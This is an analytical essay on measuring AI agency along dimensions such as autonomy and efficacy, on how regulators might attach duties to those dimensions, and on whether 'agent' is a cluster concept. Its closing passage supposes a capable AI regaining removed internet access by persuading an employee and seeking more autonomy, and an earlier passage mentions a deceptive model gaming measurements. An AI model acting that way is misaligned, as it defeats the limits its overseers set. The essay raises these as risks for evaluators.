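Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the dimensions to refine two existing approaches to regulation. One makes safeguards proportionate to a system's overall risk, and the other sets separate rules for sectors such as transport and education. They argue that both would work better if regulators knew which properties of an agent create the risk, and they match each dimension to a different decision.

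| Dimension | Decision | For a low score | For a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How to monitor the agent | Periodic review | Continuous monitoring, with a way to override the agent |
| Efficacy | Which safety measures to require | Basic controls | Comprehensive safety measures and impact assessments |
| Goal complexity | How to verify its behaviour | Comparing outputs with instructions | Layered evaluation, or inspection of the model's internal reasoning |
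| Generality | How far the rules should reach | Rules for one domain | Rules that span several domains |

If this approach is applied to the paper's own examples, the Waymo car would need close monitoring and extensive safety measures, but rules specific to driving might be enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is more general, so it would need rules that cover several industries. Regulators could make both decisions from the separate dimensions, without adding them into a total score.

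This scheme is flawed in that it treats the dimensions one at a time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that the strength of oversight should correspond directly to an agent's level of independence. Taken literally, this would require continuous monitoring of a program that plays a simulated game all night and can't affect anything else. The opposite case is less of a problem. A simple controller that opens valves in a chemical plant has little autonomy, but its efficacy would still trigger strict safety measures. The scheme is therefore more likely to waste effort on harmless systems than to overlook dangerous ones.

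A regulator who used profiles of AI agents would have to update them as the agents and their uses change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that giving a model memory can raise its goal complexity, and that building an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users can sharply raise its efficacy.

Other researchers use the same four dimensions only to define what they study. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) defines agents by these dimensions, then examines more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance. The researchers found no benchmark that met all their criteria for government use, such as realistic tasks and measures of cost and fairness. They didn't need to score any agent, so the lack of agreed ways to measure the dimensions wasn't a problem for them, but it would be for a regulator who attached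 duties to the scores.

### Legal limits on traits inside a model

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, September 2025) proposes measuring preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence from a model's internal activity and adjusting each with a slider. Each slider would run from −1 to 1, and an automatic controller would keep the measured trait near the chosen setting.

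Four legal uses have been proposed for these measurements. Regulators could require tests before release, like crash tests for cars, to check that a system stays within its agency limits under adversarial conditions. They could also set lower limits for sensitive uses. Insurers could charge more for highly agentic systems, which would reward companies for safer designs. Governments could ban the development and deployment of any system above a set level of agency, similar to their limits on emissions.

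Boddy and Joseph propose this approach but don't build the sliders or test whether the measurements predict harm. They acknowledge that the approach needs validation across different domains and kinds of agent.

Even if the measurements worked, Boddy and Joseph's maximum "agency levels" would need a rule for combining the three traits they measure, and the proposal doesn't give one. Suppose a regulator set the ceiling at an average of 0.5. A system with scores of 0.9 for independence, 0.9 for persistence and −0.6 for rigidity would average 0.4 and be legal, even though it works almost entirely alone and rarely gives up. A separate ceiling for each trait would avoid this problem.

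The three traits also leave out efficacy. An assistant that drafts letters and an agent that runs a power station could have the same internal scores. Different limits for different uses would deal with this, but then the law would depend on the use as well as the measurement.

Another difficulty is that reading a model's internal activity requires access to the model itself. Nearly all the products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so most companies that sell agents couldn't take the measurements. The model developers could, but they often don't know what tools and permissions their customers add, and these help determine how independently an agent operates.

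Boddy and Joseph argue that internal measurements are harder for a deceptive model to manipulate than its outputs. That may be true, but a legal ceiling on these measurements would give the developer a reason to train the model until the readings fell, so regulators would also need to check that its behaviour had changed.

### Schemes that keep only autonomy

The scale from L1 to L5 in the second index comes from a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without user involvement, so each level describes the user's role.

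In one example, a user asks an agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and request stay the same at every level.

1. With the user as operator, the user plans the research and the agent helps on demand, for instance by suggesting search terms.
2. With the user as collaborator, the agent drafts a plan, the two divide up the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
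3. With the user as consultant, the agent leads and asks for advice. The user can pause it and request changes but may not be able to take over.
4. With the user as approver, the agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs permission for something risky.
5. With the user as observer, the agent works alone and the user can only monitor it.

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they understand as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency in this sense, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised all day. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has a lot of agency but little autonomy. Agency in their sense depends heavily on tools, so it is close to what other accounts call efficacy.

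Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", which other developers and agents could use to predict how an agent is likely to behave. Autonomy may be the most important dimension for someone connecting several agents, because an agent that stops to wait for a human can hold up all the others. To assign autonomy levels, Feng and colleagues suggest letting a user work with the agent during tests, since a test of unaided performance can't show how much user involvement the agent needs. *Defining AI Agents* likewise recommends measuring how much user involvement an agent requests.

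A certificate would be less useful for judging risk, because the background calculator and an agent that trades shares unsupervised would both be at level 5. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts the agents that organisations build for themselves into risk tiers, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. That is sensible if the agents do similar work, but an organisation can't use the level alone to judge which of two very different agents is riskier.

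Single-dimension scales are also easy to confuse. *Defining AI Agents* sets out a scale by Morris and colleagues in which "consultant" is a lower level than "collaborator", while Feng and colleagues place "consultant" higher. The order differs because Morris and colleagues describe the AI's role and Feng and colleagues describe the user's. An AI that only gives advice does less than one that shares the work, but a user who only gives advice leaves more of the work to the AI.

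### Official definitions and frameworks

Governments and international bodies name many of the same traits, but none of the main official texts of 2026 bases an obligation on an agency score.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), comes closest to using a profile. It acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is, but says that agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal set by the user. It then distinguishes an agent's "action-space", the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide how to act.

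IMDA describes action-space by which systems an agent can reach (only an isolated test environment, the organisation's own systems or outside services) and whether it can change data or only read it. Autonomy depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and how much people are involved. IMDA adapts its four levels of human involvement from the Knight essay's five, leaving out the user as consultant.

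These distinctions inform a risk assessment but aren't combined into a total score. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists factors that organisations should consider, including access to sensitive data, the scope and reversibility of actions, autonomy, task complexity and how much error the domain can tolerate. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Singapore's digital ministry presented the framework as guidance for organisations when it launched the first version in January (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), so companies have no threshold to stay below.

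Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, found no formal framework devoted to agentic AI other than Singapore's, but official bodies also use other approaches. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper from February 2026, compares existing definitions without scoring any system. According to the trade publication PPC Land, all 18 sources the paper reviews mention objectives and outputs, and most mention autonomy. Many also mention adaptiveness and influence on the environment, but only four mention data and input.

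Such counts show which traits people agree on, but not which matter most for safety. A trait may be rare in definitions because writers take it for granted. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD's post about the working paper, leaves it to future work to classify systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact, which together are close to a profile.

The official texts also disagree about terms that a law would have to settle:

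- The OECD generally reserves "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents, while IMDA applies the term to single agents too.
- *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as acting with little to no human oversight. On IMDA's lowest level of autonomy, a human approves every action, and the system is still an agent.
- The OECD working paper has a medium level of autonomy for systems that act unless a human stops them, as PPC Land reports. IMDA would probably put such a system at its highest level, because it never needs approval.

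The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes agents in terms of goals, planning, tools and reduced oversight. It uses generality to set its scope, covering AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it creates no duties.

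The European Union has binding duties, but they depend mainly on what a system is for. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) quotes an EU description of agentic AI as acting autonomously, with limited human interaction, to fulfil "goals rather than isolated tasks", but that description does not determine which duties apply. Most of the substantive obligations in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). These include systems for uses listed in an annex to the Act, and an agent that suggests diagnoses can qualify through the rules on medical devices (*AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). A hospital's diagnostic agent can therefore be high-risk even if a doctor checks everything it suggests, while a far more autonomous agent with another purpose may not be.

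General-purpose agents are hard to classify this way because they have no single use. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including the instructions and terms of service. In effect, high generality would make a system high-risk by default, and the provider could change that classification by changing the documents.

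### A legal line or a profile

The argument for a clear legal line is that it lets people know in advance whether a rule applies to them. If a duty applies to every agent that can make payments without approval, a company can check its own product and an inspector can check the agent's permissions. If the duty applied from level 4 of goal complexity, people would argue over whether a product was at level 3 or level 4.

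Profiles also require information that regulators often lack. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries, and only four of the 30 companies contacted for it sent substantive comments. A law based on profiles would first have to require companies to disclose more. A simple line requires less information, though someone still has to verify the facts it depends on.

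The case for profiles is that they fit the risk better. The Waymo car, the unsupervised calculator and the trading agent are all highly autonomous but don't need the same safeguards. Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compares eleven official and industry frameworks and objects that legal definitions treat autonomy as a single quantity. HubSpot's agents illustrate the problem, since their autonomy differs between design and operation.

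A threshold also gives companies a reason to adjust their products to fall just below it. If the index's minimum of three tool calls were a legal test, a developer could bundle ten operations into one tool so that the agent needed only one call. If the law covered agents that act without approval, the developer could add an approval button and rely on users to click it without reading. Many users probably would, judging by how often experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval.

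A company that removes an agent's ability to delete files to avoid a legal duty still makes the agent safer, which was the law's purpose. Thresholds therefore work best where the easiest way to get below them also reduces the danger. Limits on spending or on irreversible actions come close to this, although a company could still split a large payment into several small ones. A threshold based on the number of tool calls does not, because a company can bundle calls together without changing the agent's effects.

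Regulators can also check whether a safeguard works in practice. IMDA suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond to it, because people tend to over-trust systems that have been reliable. For example, a user who spends one second approving each of 200 actions is not meaningfully supervising the agent.

Companies can manipulate profiles too, by describing a product in its most restricted setting. But if each dimension triggers its own duty, lowering one score removes only the duty attached to it. The AI Act already works this way in places. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that Article 50 applies even to agents that are not high-risk, and that it attaches different duties to different features. Providers must tell people when they are interacting with an AI and mark synthetic content so that machines can recognise it. Both duties apply to an agent that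 chats with people, because its replies are synthetic text. If the agent also produces deepfakes, there is a further duty to disclose them. These features are not degrees of agency, but a legislator could treat unsupervised payments or access to physical equipment in the same way, setting a clear threshold for each instead of combining them into a total score.

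## Whether the lists are cluster concepts

A law can set one threshold for unsupervised payments and another for access to physical equipment without settling which systems are agents. But most writers who list dimensions of agency still use the word "agent", so they need a rule for applying it. If a system must have enough of the traits to count as an agent, but no particular one, then "agent" is a cluster concept. Philosophers of art have worked out the logic of such concepts in detail, because people kept finding counterexamples to traditional definitions of art.

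### Enough features, none necessary

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that board games, card games and ball games seem to have no single feature in common. They share overlapping features, as relatives do, so he called this "family resemblance". Morris Weitz soon extended the idea to art. Longworth and Scarantino (2010), in *The Disjunctive Theory of Art*, quote his view that people recognise artworks by bundles of properties, "none of which need be present but most of which are".

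Resemblance alone is too weak to sort anything. The philosopher Noël Carroll pointed out that an alien's carburettor resembles a Rodin sculpture, since both are material objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* adds that specifying the right kind of resemblance amounts to giving a definition. Berys Gaut accepted the need to specify. In "'Art' as a Cluster Concept" (2000), he treats a concept as a cluster if there is a list of features that meets four conditions:

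- Anything with all the features falls under the concept.
- Some smaller sets of the features are also enough.
- No single feature is necessary.
- Anything that falls under the concept has at least one of the features.

Gaut suggests ten features that count towards something being art, including beauty, emotional expression, intellectual challenge, skill and the intention to make art. Having only some of them can be enough. Ancient Egyptian art, for example, is beautiful, skilful and expressive, although it is neither individual nor intellectually challenging and its makers did not intend to make art in the modern sense. Gaut also allows borderline cases, because it can be unclear whether a particular set of features is enough.

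Aaron Meskin pointed out that these conditions allow irrelevant features to count towards a concept. If someone adds "made on a Thursday" to the list, all eleven features together are still enough, some smaller sets are still enough, no feature is necessary, and every artwork still has at least one. Being made on a Thursday would therefore count towards being art. Longworth and Scarantino exclude such features by defining a concept through its minimally sufficient sets, which are enough for the concept to apply but would not be if any one member were removed. "Made on a Thursday" belongs to no such set, because any set that is enough with it is also enough without it.

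Cluster concepts can also have necessary features. If the only minimally sufficient sets are P with Q and P with R, then P is necessary but not sufficient, and no other feature is necessary. Gaut himself accepted that art has one necessary feature, since an artwork has to be the product of an action. An account of agency can therefore include a necessary feature and still resemble a cluster concept. It is a traditional definition only if its necessary features are jointly sufficient.

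### What a weighted sum cannot do

Prototype theory, from psychology, is easy to confuse with a cluster account. It holds that people remember the typical features of a category, weight them by how typical they are, and count anything whose total passes a threshold as a member. A robin easily passes as a bird, and a penguin passes by a smaller margin because it doesn't fly. A weighted list with a threshold meets Gaut's four conditions as long as no single feature is needed to reach the threshold.

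Gaut's own account has no weights or threshold. Fokt (2014) explains in *The Cluster Account of Art* that Gaut denies that just any eight of the ten features would make something art, and that he thinks nobody can weight them reliably. People have to judge whether each combination is enough. A philosophy paper, for example, can be original, formally complex and intellectually challenging without being art. Prototype theory may also answer a different question, since it describes how people sort things, not necessarily what makes something art.

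Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981), in *Linear separability in classification learning*, call categories linearly separable if a weighted sum of features can divide them perfectly. Some cluster concepts are not linearly separable. A hypothetical example is a rule that counts a system as an agent if it has both planning and coherence, or both autonomy and efficacy. This rule meets all four of Gaut's conditions.

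| System | Planning | Coherence | Autonomy | Efficacy | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adviser that follows one plan through a long conversation but speaks only when asked | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A simple robot that starts by itself and clears rubbish | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A program that starts by itself and keeps dropping its plans, with no means of acting | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
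| A machine that does one job steadily whenever a worker starts it | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

No weights can reproduce the last column. The adviser and the robot must each score above the cutoff, and their two scores together include each of the four weights once, so the weights must add up to more than twice the cutoff. But the scores of the program and the machine also include each weight once between them, and neither may be above the cutoff, so that same total must be no more than twice the cutoff.

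People seem to have little difficulty with categories that aren't linearly separable. Medin and Schwanenflugel ran four experiments on whether linearly separable categories are easier to learn, and found no evidence that separability is a major constraint on how people classify. When other psychologists repeated one of the experiments with 270 students, using shapes that varied in outline, size and shading, the students learned the non-separable categories more easily. If the ordinary concept of an agent isn't separable either, nobody can reproduce it by changing the weights in a total score.

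With graded scores, even a simple rule can fail the test. Suppose an agent needs at least 3 out of 5 for both autonomy and goal complexity. Systems that score (3, 3) and (5, 5) qualify, while systems that score (5, 2) and (2, 5) do not. If a weighted sum with a cutoff gave the same results, the sum at (3.5, 3.5) would have to be below the cutoff, because that point is halfway between the two failures. It would also have to reach the cutoff, because the point lies between (3, 3) and (5, 5). A rule that sets a minimum for every dimension, as the second AI Agent Index does, is therefore different from a minimum weighted total, whatever the weights.

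### Mechanisms and required properties

Richard Boyd used clusters to describe natural kinds, such as biological species. Members of a species have many features in common, though not always the same ones. Boyd argued that a mechanism, such as interbreeding, keeps the features together, and he called these kinds "homeostatic property clusters". *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (de Canson) applies the idea to medicine. A disease's underlying process explains why its symptoms, its response to treatments and its likely course tend to go together.

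Gaut's conditions concern when a word applies, so they require no mechanism. Art could be a cluster concept even if skill and beauty occurred together in it only by chance. Boyd, by contrast, makes a claim about the world that researchers can test by looking for the mechanism.

A cluster concept also differs from a concept with one required property that comes in degrees. A loan requires a debt, which may be large or small. The interest rate and repayment period help describe what kind of loan it is, but a high interest rate does not make a debt a loan. Someone could score loans on size, interest rate and repayment period without treating "loan" as a cluster concept.

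### A score on most of the traits

Ngo comes close to stating a cluster rule in his reply to a commenter who doubted that a goal-directed agent must have one goal forever. He wrote that something should count as a goal-directed agent if it "scores highly on most of these criteria", even if it isn't perfect on all of them. He added that restricted planning contributes to a lack of goal-directedness but doesn't guarantee it. This is very similar to Gaut's idea of a feature that counts towards a concept.

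If each trait is either present or absent, and "most" means at least four out of six, 22 of the 64 possible combinations qualify: 15 with four traits, 6 with five and 1 with all six. Ngo's rule then meets all four of Gaut's conditions, and the 15 sets of four are the minimally sufficient sets. However, the rule is also a weighted sum with equal weights, so it resembles prototype theory more than Gaut's case-by-case inspection.

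Some of the 15 sets probably don't describe an agent. A system with self-awareness, planning, consequentialism and coherence is a convincing agent. It is much harder to imagine a system that has self-awareness, scale, coherence and flexibility but neither considers plans nor compares their outcomes. Ngo defines every trait except self-awareness in terms of plans, so a system without plans could have only self-awareness.

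Read strictly, Ngo's list makes at least a little planning necessary for agency, though not a high score on it. His remark that an agent must keep a goal for more than a few minutes likewise suggests that some coherence is necessary. Ngo may not intend such a strict reading, because he credits most animals with consequentialism without mentioning planning. If he does intend it, his account is a cluster account with minimum requirements, which Longworth and Scarantino allow but Gaut's conditions do not.

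The first AI Agent Index used a looser rule. Its researchers looked for a significant combination of Chan and colleagues' four characteristics but did not specify which combinations were enough, so they had to judge each product, much as Gaut would inspect each set of features. They also compared products with ChatGPT-4o, but avoided the carburettor problem by specifying the four respects in which to compare them.

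The second edition requires a minimum level of each of its four properties, so its rule is a traditional definition whose conditions are thresholds on graded scales. The people working on the index made this change because they needed a rule that was easier to check, not because they had discovered a new fact about agency. This suggests that the choice between a cluster and a definition can depend on what the rule is used for.

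### Required features with a profile on top

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality the "core constitutive properties" of AI agency. They also hold that an agent must have a goal and be able to interact with and influence an environment. Their account therefore fails Gaut's condition that no feature of a cluster concept is necessary.

Their scales do not always follow this rule. The lowest level of impact describes an "AI agent" that can observe its environment but not change it. By their own statement about influence, such a system is not an agent. Perhaps they use the word loosely there, since they also give these systems a score of zero for efficacy.

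Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are less clear about what they consider enough for agency. They describe AI agents as acting across multiple domains with limited external control, which would exclude AlphaGo if it were a strict requirement. They profile AlphaGo, but they introduce their four examples as kinds of "AI agent or proto-agent" without specifying which are which. If a goal and some influence are enough, they have a traditional definition. If a system also needs either some autonomy or some generality, they have a cluster concept with two necessary features, though their profiles would be the same in either case.

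Dung begins with a rule that looks even less like a traditional definition, but his account reduces to one in which a system is an agent if, and only if, it is minimally goal-directed. The rule is that a system is not an agent if it falls below the minimum on all five dimensions, so a system that reached the minimum on just one would be an agent. Dung also holds that autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality presuppose minimal goal-directedness, which is the fifth dimension. A system that reaches the minimum on any dimension is therefore minimally goal-directed.

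This result depends on the presupposition that autonomy and efficacy require a goal. Without it, the robot that moves at random would reach the minimum on both and count as an agent. Someone who rejects the presupposition could still keep Dung's conclusion by directly requiring agents to be goal-directed.

On his account, a system must be goal-directed to be an agent, and goal-directedness comes in degrees. The other dimensions describe how a system pursues its goals, but they don't determine whether it is an agent.

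### Degrees without a category

Shavit and colleagues see no clear line between agents and other AI systems, so they measure agenticness without defining a category of agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel nonetheless list this account among seven definitions of an agent, quoting a sentence that describes agentic systems as consistently contributing to goals over an extended period, "without their behavior having been specified in advance". The sentence is better read as a description of the upper end of a scale than as a strict definition, which would make consistency, duration and a lack of prior specification all necessary. Each of these is a matter of degree, and Shavit and colleagues reserve "agentic AI systems" for systems with a high degree of agenticness.

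Chan and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree, without a cutoff. They do classify some factory robots as lacking agency, but they give no general rule from which this follows.

| Account | What makes a system an agent | Necessary features | Closest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nwana | At least two of three attributes, read literally | None | Cluster |
| Ngo | High scores on most of six traits | Perhaps minimal planning and coherence | Cluster, close to a weighted sum |
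| First AI Agent Index | A significant combination of four characteristics, and more agency than ChatGPT-4o | Not stated | Close to a cluster |
| Second AI Agent Index | A minimum on each of four properties | All four | Traditional definition |
| Bengio and colleagues | Intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness | All three | Traditional definition with graded conditions |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | At least a goal and some influence on an environment | Both of these | Required features with a profile |
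| Dung | Minimal goal-directedness | Goal-directedness | One required property with a profile |
| Shavit and colleagues | No line drawn | None stated | Degrees without a category |
| Chan and colleagues | No general line drawn | None stated | Degrees without a category |

### Clusters under another name

The lists are arguably all clusters, whatever their authors call them. The philosopher P.D. Magnus, in *clusters without cluster concepts* (2022), describes how philosophers usually arrive at a cluster. They try to state necessary and sufficient conditions, counterexamples defeat each attempt, and they are left with several features that all seem relevant. Ngo similarly found problems with three definitions of agency and then offered a list.

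The extreme cases also fit the idea that agency is a cluster concept. Ngo thinks that a calculator probably has none of the traits on his list and that the traditional picture of AGI has all of them, and few people would hesitate to call the AGI an agent but not the calculator. Between these extremes, writers readily apply the word to systems with very uneven scores. Someone who looked only at how these writers use "agent", and not at their official statements about it, might well conclude that it is a cluster concept.

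The trouble with this argument is that people can measure something without using the measurements to classify it. A coach can score runners for speed, endurance and strength without a theory of what makes someone a runner. Longworth and Scarantino require every feature in a cluster to make a difference, which gives a way to tell measuring from classifying. A trait belongs to a cluster for agency only if there is some combination of traits in which losing it would stop a system from being an agent.

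On Dung's account, only goal-directedness passes that test. A goal-directed system could lose all its autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality and still be an agent. These four dimensions are irrelevant to whether a system is an agent, though highly relevant to how dangerous or capable it is. Shavit and colleagues' components also fail the test, because their account gives no verdict on whether a system is an agent that the components could change. The cluster reading is therefore right about Nwana and largely right about Ngo, but it misdescribes most of the later accounts.

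Magnus thinks the cluster account of art is a mistake. With Christy Mag Uidhir, he has argued that there may be no single concept of art, because different concepts serve different purposes. One could say the same of agency. A researcher worried about power-seeking might need a concept based on planning and long-term goals, while a court might need one based on who approved an action.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a reply to this pluralism. A person and a diet can be healthy in different senses, but the senses are connected because a healthy diet helps to make a person healthy. Several concepts of agency might likewise centre on the pursuit of goals. Permission to spend money would then count as agentic because it lets a system pursue a goal without asking. This reply fits Dung's account well and explains why traits as different as planning and tool access appear on the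 same lists.

### Whether anything could refute a cluster

Critics complain that cluster accounts can be revised to fit any counterexample. If someone finds an artwork with none of Gaut's ten features, he can add an eleventh. Gaut accepts this because he is defending the form of the account, not the particular list. But a supporter of traditional definitions could also revise the conditions after every counterexample, so the failure of past definitions would no longer be a reason to prefer a cluster. In *The Cluster Account of Art Defended* (2005), Gaut answered several critics and still maintained that art cannot be defined.

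There are 63 ways to define an agent by requiring one or more of Ngo's six traits. Allowing any rule under which gaining a trait never stops a system from being an agent raises the number to more than 7.8 million. With so many rules available, finding one that fits everybody's judgements about a few dozen systems would be unsurprising and would provide little evidence that agency is a cluster.

Longworth and Scarantino have a good answer for particular clusters. Once someone lists the minimally sufficient sets, each set is a claim that can be wrong. Ngo's "most" is already definite enough for this. It implies that a system with self-awareness, scale, coherence and flexibility is an agent even if it has little planning or consequentialism, which a critic can dispute. Ngo could then remove that set, but he would be changing his account and would need to give a reason. The objection that Longworth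 and Scarantino answer has more force against the first AI Agent Index, whose researchers never committed themselves to particular combinations.

They also argue that a cluster concept explains why so many rival definitions seem partly right. Each definition may have picked out one set of features that is sufficient, so a counterexample shows only that other sets are sufficient too. This is plausible for agency too, where some definitions focus on the intentional stance, others on internal search and others on adaptation. But these definitions could also seem partly right because all three are imperfect ways of detecting the pursuit of goals.

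Fokt objects that a cluster concept is impractical even if nobody keeps revising it. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, and someone who follows Gaut must decide whether each is enough for the concept to apply, not enough or borderline. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales of six levels would require slightly more decisions, since they have 6⁴ = 1,296 possible profiles. But one judgement can settle many cases, because if a set of features is enough, every larger set that includes it is also enough.

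Fokt raises a more troubling objection based on history. People call Duccio's *Maestà*, an altarpiece from the early fourteenth century, highly creative because it made small changes to the usual image of the Virgin Mary. A modern painter who changed as little would get no such credit. Either "creative" means something different for each period, which adds a great many features to the list, or each period has its own cluster, in which case the period's practices seem to determine what counts as art and the list only records them.

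The first AI Agent Index had the same difficulty on a much shorter timescale, because it required systems to have more agency than ChatGPT-4o. If each new edition had compared products with the latest ordinary chatbot, a product could have stopped qualifying as an agent without changing. Fixed levels avoid this problem. An agent that can make three tool calls unaided meets the second edition's minimum for goal complexity whatever its competitors can do, although the researchers may still raise the minimum later.

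### Who chooses the features

Cluster accounts also need a reason for including some features and leaving out others, and typicality is not enough. Longworth and Scarantino point out that artists typically have surnames beginning with a letter between A and Z, but this doesn't help identify art. Similarly, most current AI agents run on language models, but few people would make that a criterion of agency, because it would exclude animals and AlphaGo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if a list is incomplete, its defenders need a principle for extending it.

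A badly chosen feature is especially harmful under a counting rule. Suppose someone adds "trained on a Thursday" to Ngo's six traits and keeps the rule that an agent needs most of them. Four out of seven is a majority, so a system with only three of Ngo's traits would count as an agent if it was trained on a Thursday. Under Gaut's original conditions, the irrelevant feature would have no effect. One advantage of the counting rule is that an irrelevant feature is easier to notice and remove when it changes verdicts.

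Longworth and Scarantino would keep a feature only if it affects whether at least one thing falls under the concept. They admit that any such judgement is tentative, since someone may later find a counterexample. The test also depends on already having reliable judgements about which systems are agents. People disagree about this even for chatbots, so there are far fewer agreed cases to test features against than there are for art, which has thousands of undisputed examples.

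Dung instead justifies his dimensions by their usefulness, which he says can be understood in two ways. Usefulness may be evidence that the dimensions capture what agency is, because a true account would help to explain things. Or it may be the whole aim, in which case researchers are designing a concept for a purpose and don't need to discover the nature of agency. He leaves the choice open. Either way, a feature belongs on the list only if it helps to answer some question, which rules out "made on a Thursday".

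The difficulty is that different features matter for different questions. Dung thinks at least four of his dimensions matter to the risk of AI seeking power, but he is unsure about intentionality. A system that can reflect on its goals and revise them might be less predictable, and so more dangerous, or it might be less inclined to seek power. But when he discusses whether agency could give a being moral status, he treats intentionality as one of the most important dimensions and leaves out autonomy and efficacy.

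He would presumably reply that one list can serve several purposes even if no purpose needs all of it. That is a fair defence of a profile, whose users can ignore irrelevant scores, but a poor one of a cluster, where every feature can affect what counts as an agent. A legislator worried about power-seeking would not want a system to escape regulation merely because it lacked a trait that matters only to moral status. Usefulness is therefore a better reason to measure these five dimensions than to combine them into one category.

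### If the features had a common cause

Boyd's sort of cluster would make the choice of features less arbitrary, because researchers could include whatever the mechanism produces. It would also let evaluators infer more from a partial test. Suppose that half of all systems have some underlying cause. Each of four traits is 90 per cent likely with the cause and 10 per cent likely without it. An evaluator who found one trait could put the chance of finding any other at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the traits were independent and equally common, the chance would be 0.5.

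The exact threshold would also matter less. With independent traits, 37.5 per cent of systems would have exactly two of the four and be hard to classify, compared with only about 5 per cent with the common cause. Most systems would have nearly all the traits or hardly any, so people who disagreed about whether an agent needs two traits or three would rarely disagree about whether a particular system is an agent.

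These advantages require only that the traits reliably occur together, and some philosophers think such stability is enough for a natural kind, even without a mechanism. But a developer who wants to make a system safer has to know what causes the traits. Bringing down a fever doesn't cure the infection behind it, so the patient's other symptoms continue. Likewise, if planning, coherence and flexibility all depended on one process inside a model, suppressing signs of planning might leave that process intact. Changing the process itself could affect all three, including abilities the developer wanted to keep.

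The evidence for a common cause is mixed. Everitt and colleagues found that models' abilities and their goal-directedness don't always go together, and a company can change a system's permissions without changing how well it plans. Ngo suggests that the traits may be correlated because training in complex and competitive environments would reward planning, flexibility and concern for the long term together. But that would explain only how the traits arose together. Boyd's mechanism also has to keep them together, so that a system that lost one would tend to regain it.

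A sufficiently capable agent could itself be such a mechanism. Dung warns that a system without autonomy or efficacy might find ways to acquire them, and Ngo expects an AI that can modify itself to have a reason to become more agentic. If a company took away such a system's internet access, the system might persuade an employee to restore it. Its goals and its ability to plan would then have increased its autonomy and efficacy again. Separate limits on each dimension work well as long as the system stays within them. For a system like this, a low score for autonomy or efficacy would reassure evaluators only temporarily, and they would also have to test whether the system tries to gain more of either.
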